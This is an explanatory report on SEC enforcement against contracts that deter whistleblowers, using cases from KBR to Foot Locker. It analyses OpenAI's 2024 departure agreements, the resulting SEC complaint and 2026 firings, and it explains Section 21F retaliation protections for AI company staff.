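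Other agreements impose confidentiality and leave no usable way to approach the SEC. D.E. Shaw, an investment firm, barred employees from sharing confidential information with anyone outside the firm, with no exception for whistleblowers. It paid $10 million in September 2023. *SEC Settlements Over Whistleblower Protections Pile Up* (Kernisky and Magee, 2023) reviews this case and two others the agency brought as its fiscal year closed. J.P. Morgan Securities, the bank's brokerage arm, paid $18 million in January 2024 over confidentiality terms in settlements with retail clients. The terms let clients answer the SEC's questions but not contact it on their own initiative. Similar terms were routine across the financial industry, according to Haynes Boone's *SEC Expands Enforcement of Whistleblower Impeding Rule to Confidentiality Agreements*.

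On 9 September 2024 the SEC announced settlements with seven listed companies (WilmerHale, *SEC Continues Scrutiny of Provisions That Might Impede Whistleblowers*, 2024). They included the credit bureau TransUnion and the hospital operator Acadia Healthcare. The companies' agreements with employees made them give up whistleblower awards, among other faults, and the seven companies agreed to pay more than $3 million in total, according to the National Law Review. That November Sanjay Wadhwa, the SEC's acting head of enforcement, highlighted the rising penalties in a speech (National Law Review, *SEC Enforcement Director Highlights Increased Penalties for Violations of Whistleblower Rule*).

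| Company | Year | Main fault | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR | 2015 | Consent of the law department | $130,000 |
| BlueLinx | 2016 | Notice to the company; award waiver | $265,000 |
| Brink's | 2022 | Notice to the company, backed by $75,000 damages | $400,000 |
| Monolith Resources | 2023 | Award waiver | $225,000 |
| D.E. Shaw | 2023 | Confidentiality without a carve-out | $10 million |
| J.P. Morgan Securities | 2024 | Clients could answer the SEC but not approach it | $18 million |
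| Seven listed companies | 2024 | Mostly award waivers | over $3 million in total |
| Foot Locker | 2026 | Award waiver | $148,000 |

The SEC imposed the two very large penalties on financial firms that it supervises directly. An AI developer is more like the other companies in the table, and most like Monolith.

### Monolith's 22 agreements

Monolith Resources is a private energy and technology company in Lincoln, Nebraska. It had 236 employees when the SEC charged it in September 2023, according to Wiley's *Think Because You Are a Private Company the SEC Is Not Your Problem? Think Again*. Between February 2020 and March 2023, 22 departing employees signed separation agreements with a standard-looking carve-out for their right to take part in government investigations, but the agreements also made them waive any money they might receive for doing so. The law firm Willkie stresses that Monolith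 never forbade anyone to report.

The SEC (2023) concluded that Monolith had still raised an impediment, because its former employees had given up a financial incentive that Congress created to get people to talk to the agency. Monolith changed its agreement and wrote to tell the people who had signed the old one that they could still accept an award. The SEC considered these steps when it set the penalty at $225,000, or about $10,200 per agreement. Monolith neither admitted nor denied the findings.

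Jason Burt, the head of the SEC's Denver office, said the Monolith case showed that both private and public companies must not discourage employees from contacting the agency. Monolith had no listed shares and employed fewer people than many AI startups. The SEC's case concerned only the agreements and alleged no fraud. Lawyers for OpenAI, or for any other AI company that used similar terms after September 2023, could hardly have claimed not to know that the rule applied to private companies.

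### Foot Locker, the first order under Atkins

The SEC announced no settlement of this kind between January 2025 and 22 May 2026, when it settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) and Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) both identify the order as the first of its kind since Paul Atkins became chairman.

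The facts of the Foot Locker case closely resemble Monolith's. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), about 148 people signed separation agreements with an award waiver between July 2020 and June 2024, which they had to do to receive severance pay. They ranged from senior executives to employees in finance, legal, supply chain and operations. The agreements expressly allowed them to file charges with the SEC and join its investigations, but the next sentence waived any award that might result.

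Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it. But it used several templates, for layoffs, resignations and individual dismissals, and it missed some of them until June. The SEC gave the company credit for cooperating but still fined it over the old agreements, even though Dick's Sporting Goods had bought Foot Locker by the time of the order and Foot Locker's shares no longer traded.

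The penalty was $148,000, and Debevoise infers that the SEC charged $1,000 per agreement. If so, the rate has fallen, since Monolith paid about ten times as much per signer and BlueLinx paid about $1,650. At $1,000 per agreement, a company would need more than 1,000 signers before its penalty exceeded the $1 million threshold for a whistleblower award.

Troutman sees the case as a continuation of policy under the previous chairman, Gary Gensler, and expects the present Commission to keep whistleblower protection a priority. Debevoise thinks the Commission may bring fewer cases and limit them to clauses that plainly break the rule. The numbers fit Debevoise's view better, because the SEC settled seven cases in a single day in 2024. Still, Foot Locker's clause allowed people to talk and only took away the award, and the SEC under Atkins treated that as a violation without any sign that the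 clause had deterred a report.

The order also reflects a change in how the SEC settles. For decades, companies that settled could not publicly deny the agency's findings. The SEC dropped that condition on 18 May 2026, four days before the Foot Locker order, so a company can now pay a penalty over its departure agreements and tell its staff that it did nothing wrong.

### Repairing a departure agreement

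Suppose the lawyers at Ruth's company hear about Foot Locker and add a carve-out to her departure agreement. Their first draft reads:

> You will not share confidential information with anyone outside the company. You may still file a charge with a government agency, but you give up any resulting payment, and you will tell our legal department promptly if an agency contacts you.

This draft would probably break the rule in two ways. It includes an award waiver, which the SEC penalized BlueLinx, Monolith and Foot Locker for using. It also requires employees to report contact with an agency. The SEC charged the video game company Activision Blizzard in 2023 over a similar term in its separation agreements, which required employees to notify the company if an agency asked them for information about a report. The SEC brought the charge although the agreements also said that nothing prevented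 employees from reporting to the government.

The draft has a less obvious weakness too. It lets Ruth "file a charge", a phrase from employment law that suggests a discrimination complaint. She might reasonably wonder whether she could send the SEC her notes on the security test, or speak to an investigator who telephoned her. A better version would read:

> You may report possible violations of law to the SEC or any other government agency, answer its questions and give it documents, including confidential ones. You do not need our permission and do not have to tell us. You may accept and keep any award. If anything else in this agreement or in our policies conflicts with this paragraph, this paragraph prevails.

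Each part corrects a problem from an earlier case. KBR had required employees to get permission, Brink's and BlueLinx had required them to notify the company, and BlueLinx had also required them to give up any award. In its replacement form, KBR told employees that they did not need authorization or have to notify the company. The replacement clauses at BlueLinx and Brink's also covered documents and awards.

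The last sentence of the new version deals with contradictions. In 2021, the SEC charged Guggenheim Securities, an investment firm whose code of conduct let employees report possible violations to the government. Its compliance manual forbade them to contact a regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department. The manual also said that the stricter policy applied where two policies conflicted, so an employee who had read both documents could not rely on the code's permission. Even without such a rule, an employee with no lawyer has to guess which sentence a court would enforce, and a cautious one will keep quiet because she may lose her severance or equity if she guesses wrong.

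BlueLinx's carve-out let employees file a charge with an agency only if the law required the company to allow it, so a departing employee would have needed to know securities law to understand what they had agreed to.

A lawful agreement can still be strict. Ruth's company may forbid her to give its model weights to a competitor, and it may keep its lawyers' advice confidential within the limits of the rule's exception. It may also pay her to give up her own legal claims against it. Griffith and Jones think a company can ask a departing employee to waive further money from the company, as opposed to an SEC award, though they caution that the SEC has given no clear guidance on this.

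No company has to copy the wording of an earlier settlement. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce made this point in *A Caution on the Limits of Authority* (2022) about the replacement clause at Brink's, which covered every government agency and all the company's US employment agreements. She agreed that Brink's had broken the rule but argued that the SEC had no power to demand so broad a clause, because the rule concerns only communication with the SEC.

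### What a company has to do after a settlement

A typical settlement includes an order not to break the rule again, a civil penalty and a promise to change the agreements. The penalty goes to the government, and the people who signed the faulty contracts get none of it, though they may receive a letter.

KBR agreed to make reasonable efforts to contact employees in the United States who had signed its form since August 2011. It had to send them a copy of the order and a statement that they didn't need permission to talk to a government agency, and prove to the SEC that it had done so. BlueLinx made a similar agreement, which covered the freedom both to report and to accept an award, according to the SEC's *Company Paying Penalty for Violating Key Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2016).

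These letters may do more good than the penalties. A corrected template protects employees who resign later, but an engineer who left two years earlier still has no reason to think that any of the old agreement is void. The Foot Locker order does not require the company to send such letters, so some of the 148 signers may never learn that they can accept an award.

Ruth can't bring a case under the rule herself, but she can send the SEC a copy of her agreement as a tip. In most of these cases, the contract was the main evidence. SEC staff can't give her legal advice about the contract.

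### The dispute over the SEC's authority

Some lawyers doubt that the SEC had the power to write this rule. National Law Review's *Does SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend to Any Person* argues that Section 21F forbids employers from retaliating against whistleblowers but doesn't forbid anyone from impeding them. Because the SEC's rule applies to everyone and doesn't define "impede", the article says, the agency could arguably charge an airline for cancelling a whistleblower's flight to a meeting with SEC staff. The SEC defended the rule by appealing to the statute's purpose, but the article replies that Congress never authorized the agency to make rules for purposes the statute doesn't state. Bishop's *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority* raised the question again after the seven settlements of September 2024.

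An airline that cancels a flight in bad weather isn't acting *to* impede anyone. But reading the rule to require a purpose creates a difficulty for the SEC, because KBR could then have replied that its form was meant to protect internal investigations, the purpose written on the form. The SEC considered how the form might affect a witness and did not ask why KBR used it.

Peirce accepts the rule but thinks the SEC has stretched it. Her main example is the case against David Hansen, a co-founder of a technology company. After an employee raised concerns that the company was overstating its number of paying customers, Hansen cut off the employee's access to company systems. Someone then used passwords saved on the employee's work laptop to get into his personal accounts. The SEC charged Hansen with impeding the employee's communication with the agency. According to Holland & Knight's *Overblown*,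 Peirce objected that the employee had sent his tip a month earlier and that there was no evidence Hansen knew about it. Hansen behaved badly on this account, but it is hard to see which communication with the SEC he impeded.

The SEC's defence of the rule begins with Section 21F, which authorizes the agency to issue rules that are necessary or appropriate to carry out the section, consistent with its purposes. Congress offered insiders money and confidentiality so that they would report. If an employer could cancel both with a paragraph in a severance agreement, the offer would mean little at any company that included one. On this view, the ban serves the statute's existing purpose and doesn't add a new one.

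One federal court has ruled on the question, in a case where the alleged misconduct was unusually serious. Collector's Coffee was a private company supposed to be building an auction site for sports memorabilia. The SEC accused its founder, Mykalai Kontilai, of taking more than $6 million of investors' money. The company made some investors who wanted their money back promise not to initiate contact with regulators. The 2017 version of the promise allowed them to answer a subpoena. According to Kramer Levin's *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers*, the SEC's complaint alleged that the company still sued investors who answered one, and told other investors about the lawsuit.

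Kontilai and the company argued that the SEC had exceeded its authority because Section 21F protects employees, not investors. Judge Victor Marrero rejected the argument in July 2021. The statute defines a whistleblower as "any individual", and he found nothing in its text suggesting that Congress meant to protect only employees. He also rejected a free-speech defence, since nobody has a constitutional right to enforce an illegal contract term in court. That November, in *SEC v. Collector’s Coffee Inc*, Marrero (2021) reaffirmed both conclusions and ruled for the SEC without a trial. It was the first federal ruling on whether the rule protects investors, according to Arnold & Porter's *In Case of First Impression, Federal Court Rules that Whistleblower Protections Extend* (2022).

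The decision gives the SEC limited support. It is one trial judge's ruling, so it does not bind other courts. Marrero mainly addressed whom the statute protects, and critics can accept his view while still asking where Congress forbade anyone to impede communication with the SEC. The case also involved an outright ban on contacting the SEC, backed by a lawsuit, so it leaves open whether a company impedes communication when it lets people talk to the SEC but takes away their whistleblower award.

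Since then, the Supreme Court has also ruled, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its authority instead of deferring to the agency, as Wilson Sonsini's *Chevron Is Overruled* (2024) explains. The Second Circuit, which hears appeals from New York, has already used the decision in an SEC case, according to Renshaw, Hacker and Keating's *How 2nd Circ. Gave Loper Bright Real Force In SEC Cases* (2026). A challenge to Rule 21F-17 would therefore have a better chance now than in 2021.

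A challenge to the rule could still fail, because *Loper Bright* also recognizes that Congress can give an agency discretion, in which case the court decides how far that discretion extends. Section 21F's grant of rulemaking authority is broad and refers to the section's purposes. Marrero relied on the statute's words and aims, and a judge can still do that. The rule looks safest where a contract forbids contact with the SEC or requires permission for it, because those terms clearly obstruct communication. Its application to award waivers is more vulnerable, because the SEC has to argue that removing a financial reason to report counts as impeding communication with it, and no court has yet tested that argument.

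Companies have had little reason to test the rule in court. Troutman wrote in May 2026 that every case about whistleblower protections had ended in a settlement. *Collector's Coffee* is an exception, but most cases have settled. Foot Locker settled for $148,000, which is probably less than it would have spent on legal fees to fight the SEC in court.

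## What did OpenAI's departure agreements say, and what did the 2024 complaint allege?

OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and told them they could lose equity they had already earned if they refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged the equity terms and apologised for them. After the departure terms became public in May 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke Rule 21F-17. Neither the SEC nor any court has publicly ruled on that allegation.

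### Kokotajlo's refusal and the Vox reports

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later, according to Time's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. He refused to sign the departure agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he didn't yet know what he would say. Refusing put at risk about $2 million in equity, which he estimated was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still had to honour the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining, so he could give his opinion of OpenAI but could not reveal what he had learned inside.

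Piper (2024) first reported the terms of OpenAI's departure agreements on 17 May in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. In a passage that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, she described an agreement that barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. This secrecy helps explain why outsiders knew nothing about the terms for years. Anyone who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

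Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said he hadn't known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier, according to a second Vox report on 22 May.

The same report made Altman's account harder to believe. Vox had obtained the incorporation documents of the holding company that manages employees' equity. Several passages gave OpenAI wide power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Altman had signed the documents on 10 April 2023, the date on OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). Kwon had signed an exit letter that explicitly stated the equity condition.

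Altman's signature proves that he approved the terms but not that he knew them, because a chief executive can sign a long agreement without reading every clause. Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former employees asked in April 2025 to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a declaration to the court, a former researcher accused Altman of lying about what he had known of the terms.

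### Seven days to sign

Under OpenAI's equity grants, a departing employee had 60 days to sign a release of legal claims or lose any vested equity. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI gave employees only seven days to sign the release it sent them. When people asked for more time to find a lawyer, the company pushed back. A representative told one of them that not signing "could impact your equity".

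One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped saying that it could cancel his equity and instead told him that it would exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which a private company lets current and former staff sell their shares for cash. OpenAI could exclude him from every sale and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity. Asked about this, the company told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but did not address whether their access depended on what they had signed.

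Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". A lawyer who drafts such agreements was less critical, according to *OpenAI Fallout* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024). This lawyer told Mowshowitz that most of what OpenAI did was standard practice, but objected to the seven-day deadline because 21 days would be more typical. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI always extended the deadline when people insisted. That helped only employees who were willing to risk most of their savings by insisting.

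### What the contract said

OpenAI (2024) sent a departing employee an exit letter and a general release, which sets out the terms of the agreement in numbered paragraphs. The employee's name is blacked out, but the terms are legible.

| Paragraph | Term |
|---|---|
| 1 | The employee keeps vested equity in exchange for signing |
| 5 | The employee may take part in government investigations but waives any money recovered on their behalf |
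| 10 | The employee keeps the terms of the release secret "now and forever" |
| 11 | An employee who breaches the release is liable for all resulting damages and may have to return the equity |
| 12 | The employee needs the chief operating officer's written consent to disclose proprietary information |
| 14 | The employee will not disparage OpenAI to any third party |
| 20 | Disputes go to private arbitration; the employee may still talk to agencies but waives further recovery from OpenAI |
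| 24 | The release is void unless the employee signs within seven days |

OpenAI's release offered departing employees no new money. Those who signed gave up legal claims and the right to criticise the company in exchange for keeping what they had already earned. Ruth, the hypothetical engineer, would get two months' pay for signing her departure agreement.

Under paragraph 11, an employee who broke the other terms could owe damages with no upper limit, and one who lost a dispute could also have to pay OpenAI's legal fees. By comparison, the security company Brink's charged its employees a fixed $75,000 for a breach, and the SEC still penalized it.

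Unlike Ruth's agreement, the release had a carve-out. Under paragraph 5, nothing in the release would stop the employee from filing charges with a state or federal agency, giving information or taking part in an investigation. This carve-out is OpenAI's best defence against much of the complaint.

### Releasing the people who had signed

By the evening of 22 May, OpenAI had promised Vox that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork and release former employees from the clauses they had already signed, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. In a memo to former staff, which Mowshowitz quotes from a CNBC report, OpenAI wrote that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not the person had signed.

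It is unclear how many people signed these agreements. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong forum post, used an incomplete list of former staff to estimate that over 500 might have. When the post first appeared, only five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from the non-disparagement clause, but others may have been released without reporting it. One former employee replied that OpenAI had released him from the clause but not from the duty to keep it secret, so he said nothing in public until he asked for and received the company's permission.

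The emails also differed. OpenAI told some people that it did "not intend to enforce" any of the agreement, but released others only from the clauses on disparagement and on soliciting staff or business. A former employee who now works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the legal status of such an email, because the contract could be changed only in a document signed by both sides. The former employee later received legal advice that the agreement was probably unenforceable, and thought that confidentiality agreements did more to prevent criticism, since most of what an insider could usefully say would be confidential.

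In its public statements in May, OpenAI addressed equity and criticism but did not tell former staff that they could accept a government award. Monolith Resources had told the people who signed its agreements that they could. Former staff who heard that OpenAI wouldn't enforce the agreement at all could infer that they were free to accept an award, but the others had no such assurance.

### From an open letter to the SEC

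On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. They asked the companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested equity. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards and regulators, a culture of open criticism, and protection for people who go public with confidential information after other channels have failed.

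The companies were free to refuse all of this, whereas the SEC complaint asked a regulator to enforce a rule that already applied to OpenAI. Stephen Kohn, the whistleblower lawyer who also represented John Doe in his dispute with the SEC over an award, filed it for one or more current or former employees. Nobody has publicly identified them, and it isn't known whether any of them also signed the open letter. According to *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, the complaint sought an investigation of the agreements and of any misconduct they might have deterred employees from reporting. Only the allegations about the agreements have become public.

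On 1 July, Kohn followed the complaint with a confidential letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chairman. The *Washington Post* obtained it from a source in Congress and reported on it on 13 July, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, also gave out copies. Grassley's office said legally protected whistleblowers had provided the letter, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*.

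Kohn argued in the letter that the SEC had a special duty to act because President Biden's 2023 executive order told federal agencies to help reduce the risks of AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the argument. The main legal claim doesn't depend on the order, since Rule 21F-17 applies to OpenAI just as it applied to a shoe retailer. Kohn also cited a criminal law against retaliating against people who give truthful information about federal crimes to law enforcement. He asked the SEC to make sure nobody had broken that law, but he did not say that OpenAI had.

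He asked the SEC for four remedies:

- OpenAI should hand over every contract containing a nondisclosure agreement, so that the SEC could inspect it.
- The company should tell all current and former employees about the violations and about their right to report to the authorities.
- It should pay a fine for each improper agreement, to the extent the SEC thought appropriate, as The Star's *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reported.
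- It should correct the culture of secrecy that its earlier conduct had created.

The KBR and BlueLinx settlements are clear precedents for the notices and the fines, and Kohn cited KBR to show that a company can owe a penalty even after fixing the language in its agreements. It would be much harder for an SEC order to require a change in a company's culture.

Kohn's clients may get no award even if the SEC agrees with them about every clause, because fines charged per agreement might not add up to a large penalty. If 500 people signed and the SEC charged the $1,000 per agreement that Foot Locker appears to have paid, the penalty would be $500,000, which is below the threshold for a whistleblower award. At Monolith's rate of about $10,200 per agreement, the penalty would be $5.1 million, and the whistleblowers could share between $510,000 and $1.53 million.

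### The four alleged violations

The contracts that Kohn attached to the complaint are unpublished, so outsiders can check his allegations only against the agreements that journalists have obtained. His exhibits may cover more than departure agreements, because he wrote in the letter, quoted by Legal Dive, that OpenAI had made employees sign illegal contracts "to obtain employment, severance payments, and other financial consideration".

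The threat to vested equity caused most of the public anger, but it isn't one of the four violations the complaint alleges. A company that withholds equity from someone who won't sign a contract may be acting unfairly or breaking some other law without impeding a report to the SEC. The threat matters to the complaint because it made the agreement hard to refuse and any later breach very expensive.

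Kohn first alleges that the non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Paragraph 14 of the published release fits this description. It covered statements to "any third party", which on its face includes a regulator, and its own exceptions were for legally protected rights, legal duties and official orders. But OpenAI can point to the carve-out in paragraph 5. It can also note that paragraph 14 covered only statements made in a way likely to harm its reputation, and a confidential tip might not meet that test. Kohn cited the Brink's order, but that order mainly concerned a confidentiality agreement, so it supports him only by analogy. Judged on the published text, this is his weakest allegation. It would be stronger if the exhibits include a contract with a similar clause and no carve-out.

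Kohn's argument about prior consent is stronger. Paragraph 12 required the chief operating officer's written permission to disclose proprietary information, which the release defined to include policies, operational procedures and practices. Someone like Ruth would need that permission to reveal a failed security test. He cited the KBR order, which penalized the company for a similar requirement, and three later orders.

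The carve-out doesn't fully answer this allegation. It applies to the release, but paragraph 12 also left "unaffected by this Agreement" the confidentiality agreement that employees signed when they joined. If that earlier agreement required consent and had no exception for the SEC, the carve-out may not have fixed the problem. The exhibits could settle this, because Kohn says they include contracts people signed to get their jobs.

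The carve-out is also needlessly hard to understand. The two agencies it gives as examples handle workplace discrimination and labour relations, and it doesn't mention the SEC. It refers to "filing any charges", much like the unclear first draft of Ruth's carve-out. A lawyer would probably conclude that it covers a tip to the SEC, but an engineer with seven days to sign might not. In the Guggenheim case, which Kohn also cited, the SEC did not accept permission in one document as enough when another document took it away.

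The third alleged violation is the secrecy of the agreements. Paragraph 10 let employees show the terms to a lawyer, an accountant, a tax adviser or close family, but did not list the SEC. If the contract breaks Rule 21F-17, it is also the main evidence of the violation, so a ban on sharing it would keep that evidence from the SEC. Kohn cited the case of J.P. Morgan Securities, which required clients to keep their settlements confidential. That case was more serious in one respect, because the clients also had to keep quiet about the facts behind their settlements, while paragraph 10 covered only the contract's terms. Paragraph 10 also had an exception for rights that an agreement can't waive, and paragraph 5 applied here too. OpenAI could cite both provisions in its defense, but a departing employee might have needed a lawyer to work out that they applied.

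The award waiver is Kohn's strongest allegation, because the carve-out is no defense to it. Both passages in the release that let employees talk to agencies also made them give up any money they might receive for doing so. Kohn cited the BlueLinx, Health Net and BlackRock orders, and those against the bank HomeStreet and the video streaming company Gaia. The later Foot Locker order concerned the same combination of a right to report and an award waiver.

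OpenAI's lawyers could still argue that these waivers didn't cover SEC awards. Paragraph 5 waived recovery when an agency pursued claims "on Employee's behalf", and the SEC doesn't sue on behalf of whistleblowers. Paragraph 20 waived recovery "from OpenAI", and the SEC pays whistleblowers from its own fund. This argument might work in court, but it is less likely to persuade the SEC, which looks at how a clause might affect the person reading it. An employee who reads that she is giving up any money for taking part in an investigation has little reason to think an SEC award is an exception.

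Paragraph 14 of the published release required employees to notify OpenAI's human resources department promptly if a court or government agency ordered them to provide information, so an employee subpoenaed by the SEC would have had to tell the company. The SEC had charged Activision Blizzard in 2023 over a similar requirement. Kohn's letter doesn't include this problem among its four violations, although he described those as only some of the ones he had documented.

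### OpenAI's answer and Grassley's questions

OpenAI spokeswoman Hannah Wong responded in July that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that the company had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. After Grassley wrote to the company, another spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, said the policy covered reports to any national, federal, state or local agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). She said OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and had since updated its documents.

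These answers address the first alleged violation but leave much of the rest open. A policy that protects reporting is useful to current staff, but someone who left in 2022 may never see it and may still have a contract that contradicts it. Neither spokeswoman mentioned the award waiver. In a statement on 1 August, Altman repeated that OpenAI had voided its right to cancel vested equity and had never used that right. Not having used it would not be a defence under Rule 21F-17, because the SEC doesn't need to show that a company enforced a clause.

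In a letter to Altman the same day, Grassley (2024) asked three questions and wanted answers by 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had it received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and had it allowed each disclosure?
3. How many SEC investigations had it faced since 2023, and what were the basis and outcome of each?

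An answer to the second question would have shown how the consent requirement worked in practice. An answer of zero would have been hard to interpret, since it could mean that employees had nothing to report, went to the authorities without asking, or were afraid to ask. The SEC itself won't answer the third question.

Grassley's staff had already asked OpenAI for its past and current employment agreements in two conversations in July. His spokeswoman told the *Washington Post* that the company had not yet provided them. No reply to his three questions appears to be public, though OpenAI may have answered him privately.

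Five senators led by Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, had also written to OpenAI in July about its safety commitments. The company replied on 31 July with details such as its use of more than 100 outside experts to assess GPT-4o. A week after Grassley's letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how OpenAI protected whistleblowers and handled conflicts of interest, as The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024) reported.

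### No public outcome by December 2026

The SEC has not publicly charged OpenAI over its agreements, settled with it or cleared it. An SEC spokesman told Legal Dive in July 2024 that the agency doesn't comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists. SEC investigations are also confidential, and the public usually first learns of one through a settlement or lawsuit. The public therefore can't tell whether the SEC never opened an investigation of OpenAI, closed one without action, or is still working on one.

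The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it still has until April 2029 to bring a case over an April 2024 agreement. The Foot Locker settlement, covered in Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026), came almost two years after the company's last faulty agreements. However, the SEC now brings far fewer cases overall, and a case against OpenAI becomes less likely with each year that passes. The absence of a case is weak evidence that the agreements were lawful, because the SEC can drop a sound case to free its staff for other work.

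OpenAI may eventually have to resolve some of the uncertainty itself. It filed confidentially for an IPO days before news that 42 state attorneys general were investigating its handling of user safety, data and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). OpenAI must publish a registration statement before it lists, and that statement would normally disclose an SEC investigation that mattered to investors. An investigation likely to end in a penalty of a few hundred thousand dollars might not be disclosed, given the company's size.

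### The firings of 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The company said they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

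On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face breach.

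The 2024 complaint would do little to help the three researchers even if the SEC had upheld all of it. Rule 21F-17 protects communication with the SEC, and nothing public suggests that any of them had contacted the agency. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, on whether other laws might apply. He wrote that existing law protects California workers from being fired for reporting to the government or inside their company, but that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety group. He thought there probably shouldn't be one, though he declined to judge the firings until more facts were known.

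## Who is protected from retaliation, and what changes when an AI company goes public?

Federal securities law protects staff at an AI company from retaliation if they have written to the SEC. Once the company goes public, the law also protects staff who have told only a manager. Whether the company is private or public, the law covers only reports of suspected securities violations and a few kinds of fraud.

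### Suing under Section 21F

Suppose Ruth hasn't resigned from the private AI company that misled investors about its failed security test. She writes to the SEC, and the company fires her for it. Section 21F lets her sue directly in federal court. If she wins, the U.S. Code entitles her to her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. If she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for eight months, her double back pay would be $400,000.

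The statute doesn't specify whether back pay includes equity. Ruth has 10,000 unvested options, and if a court counted only her salary, her doubled back pay might be worth less than the equity she lost.

To qualify for protection, Ruth must have given the SEC her information in writing before the company retaliated. She must also have reasonably believed that it related to a possible securities violation, according to the SEC's rule at FindLaw. She doesn't have to meet the conditions for an award, so she could still be protected if her letter reached the SEC too late to earn one.

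The statute sets one deadline for suing at six years from the retaliation and another at three years from when the employee knew, or should have known, the important facts. Nobody can sue after ten years. The statute doesn't make clear how the two shorter limits interact, so an employee who knows why her employer fired her would be safest suing within three years.

The SEC can also bring a retaliation case itself, but it rarely does. Its web page lists 34 actions over impeding reports but only five over retaliation, the first against the hedge fund adviser Paradigm Capital Management in 2014. The agency also accused Adam Rogas, the chief executive of the technology company that David Hansen co-founded, of cutting off an employee's access to company systems and then firing him. SEC staff say Section 21F doesn't specify whether its retaliation ban applies outside the United States, so it is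 unclear whether the ban protects Google DeepMind's researchers in London.

### The engineer who tells only her manager

Digital Realty Trust, a real estate investment company, fired Paul Somers, a vice president, in 2014. He had told senior managers that his supervisor had removed some internal controls, but he had not told the SEC. When he sued under Section 21F, the Supreme Court ruled against him 9–0 in February 2018 (SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*). The statute defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that courts could not dispense with that condition (Courthouse News).

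The definition is hard to read any other way, and even the justices who wrote separately agreed on the result. Somers argued, with support from the federal government's lawyers, that this reading would remove much of the law's protection. Many employees do take a problem to their manager before they think of a regulator, so his concern was reasonable.

Because of the ruling, Ruth would have no claim under Section 21F if she had told only her manager. Writing to a senator wouldn't give her one either. SEC staff point out that an employee can report to the agency before or at the same time as she reports internally.

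The ruling also works poorly with the 120-day grace period in the award rules. An employee at a private company who reports internally and uses the whole period has no protection under Section 21F for those four months.

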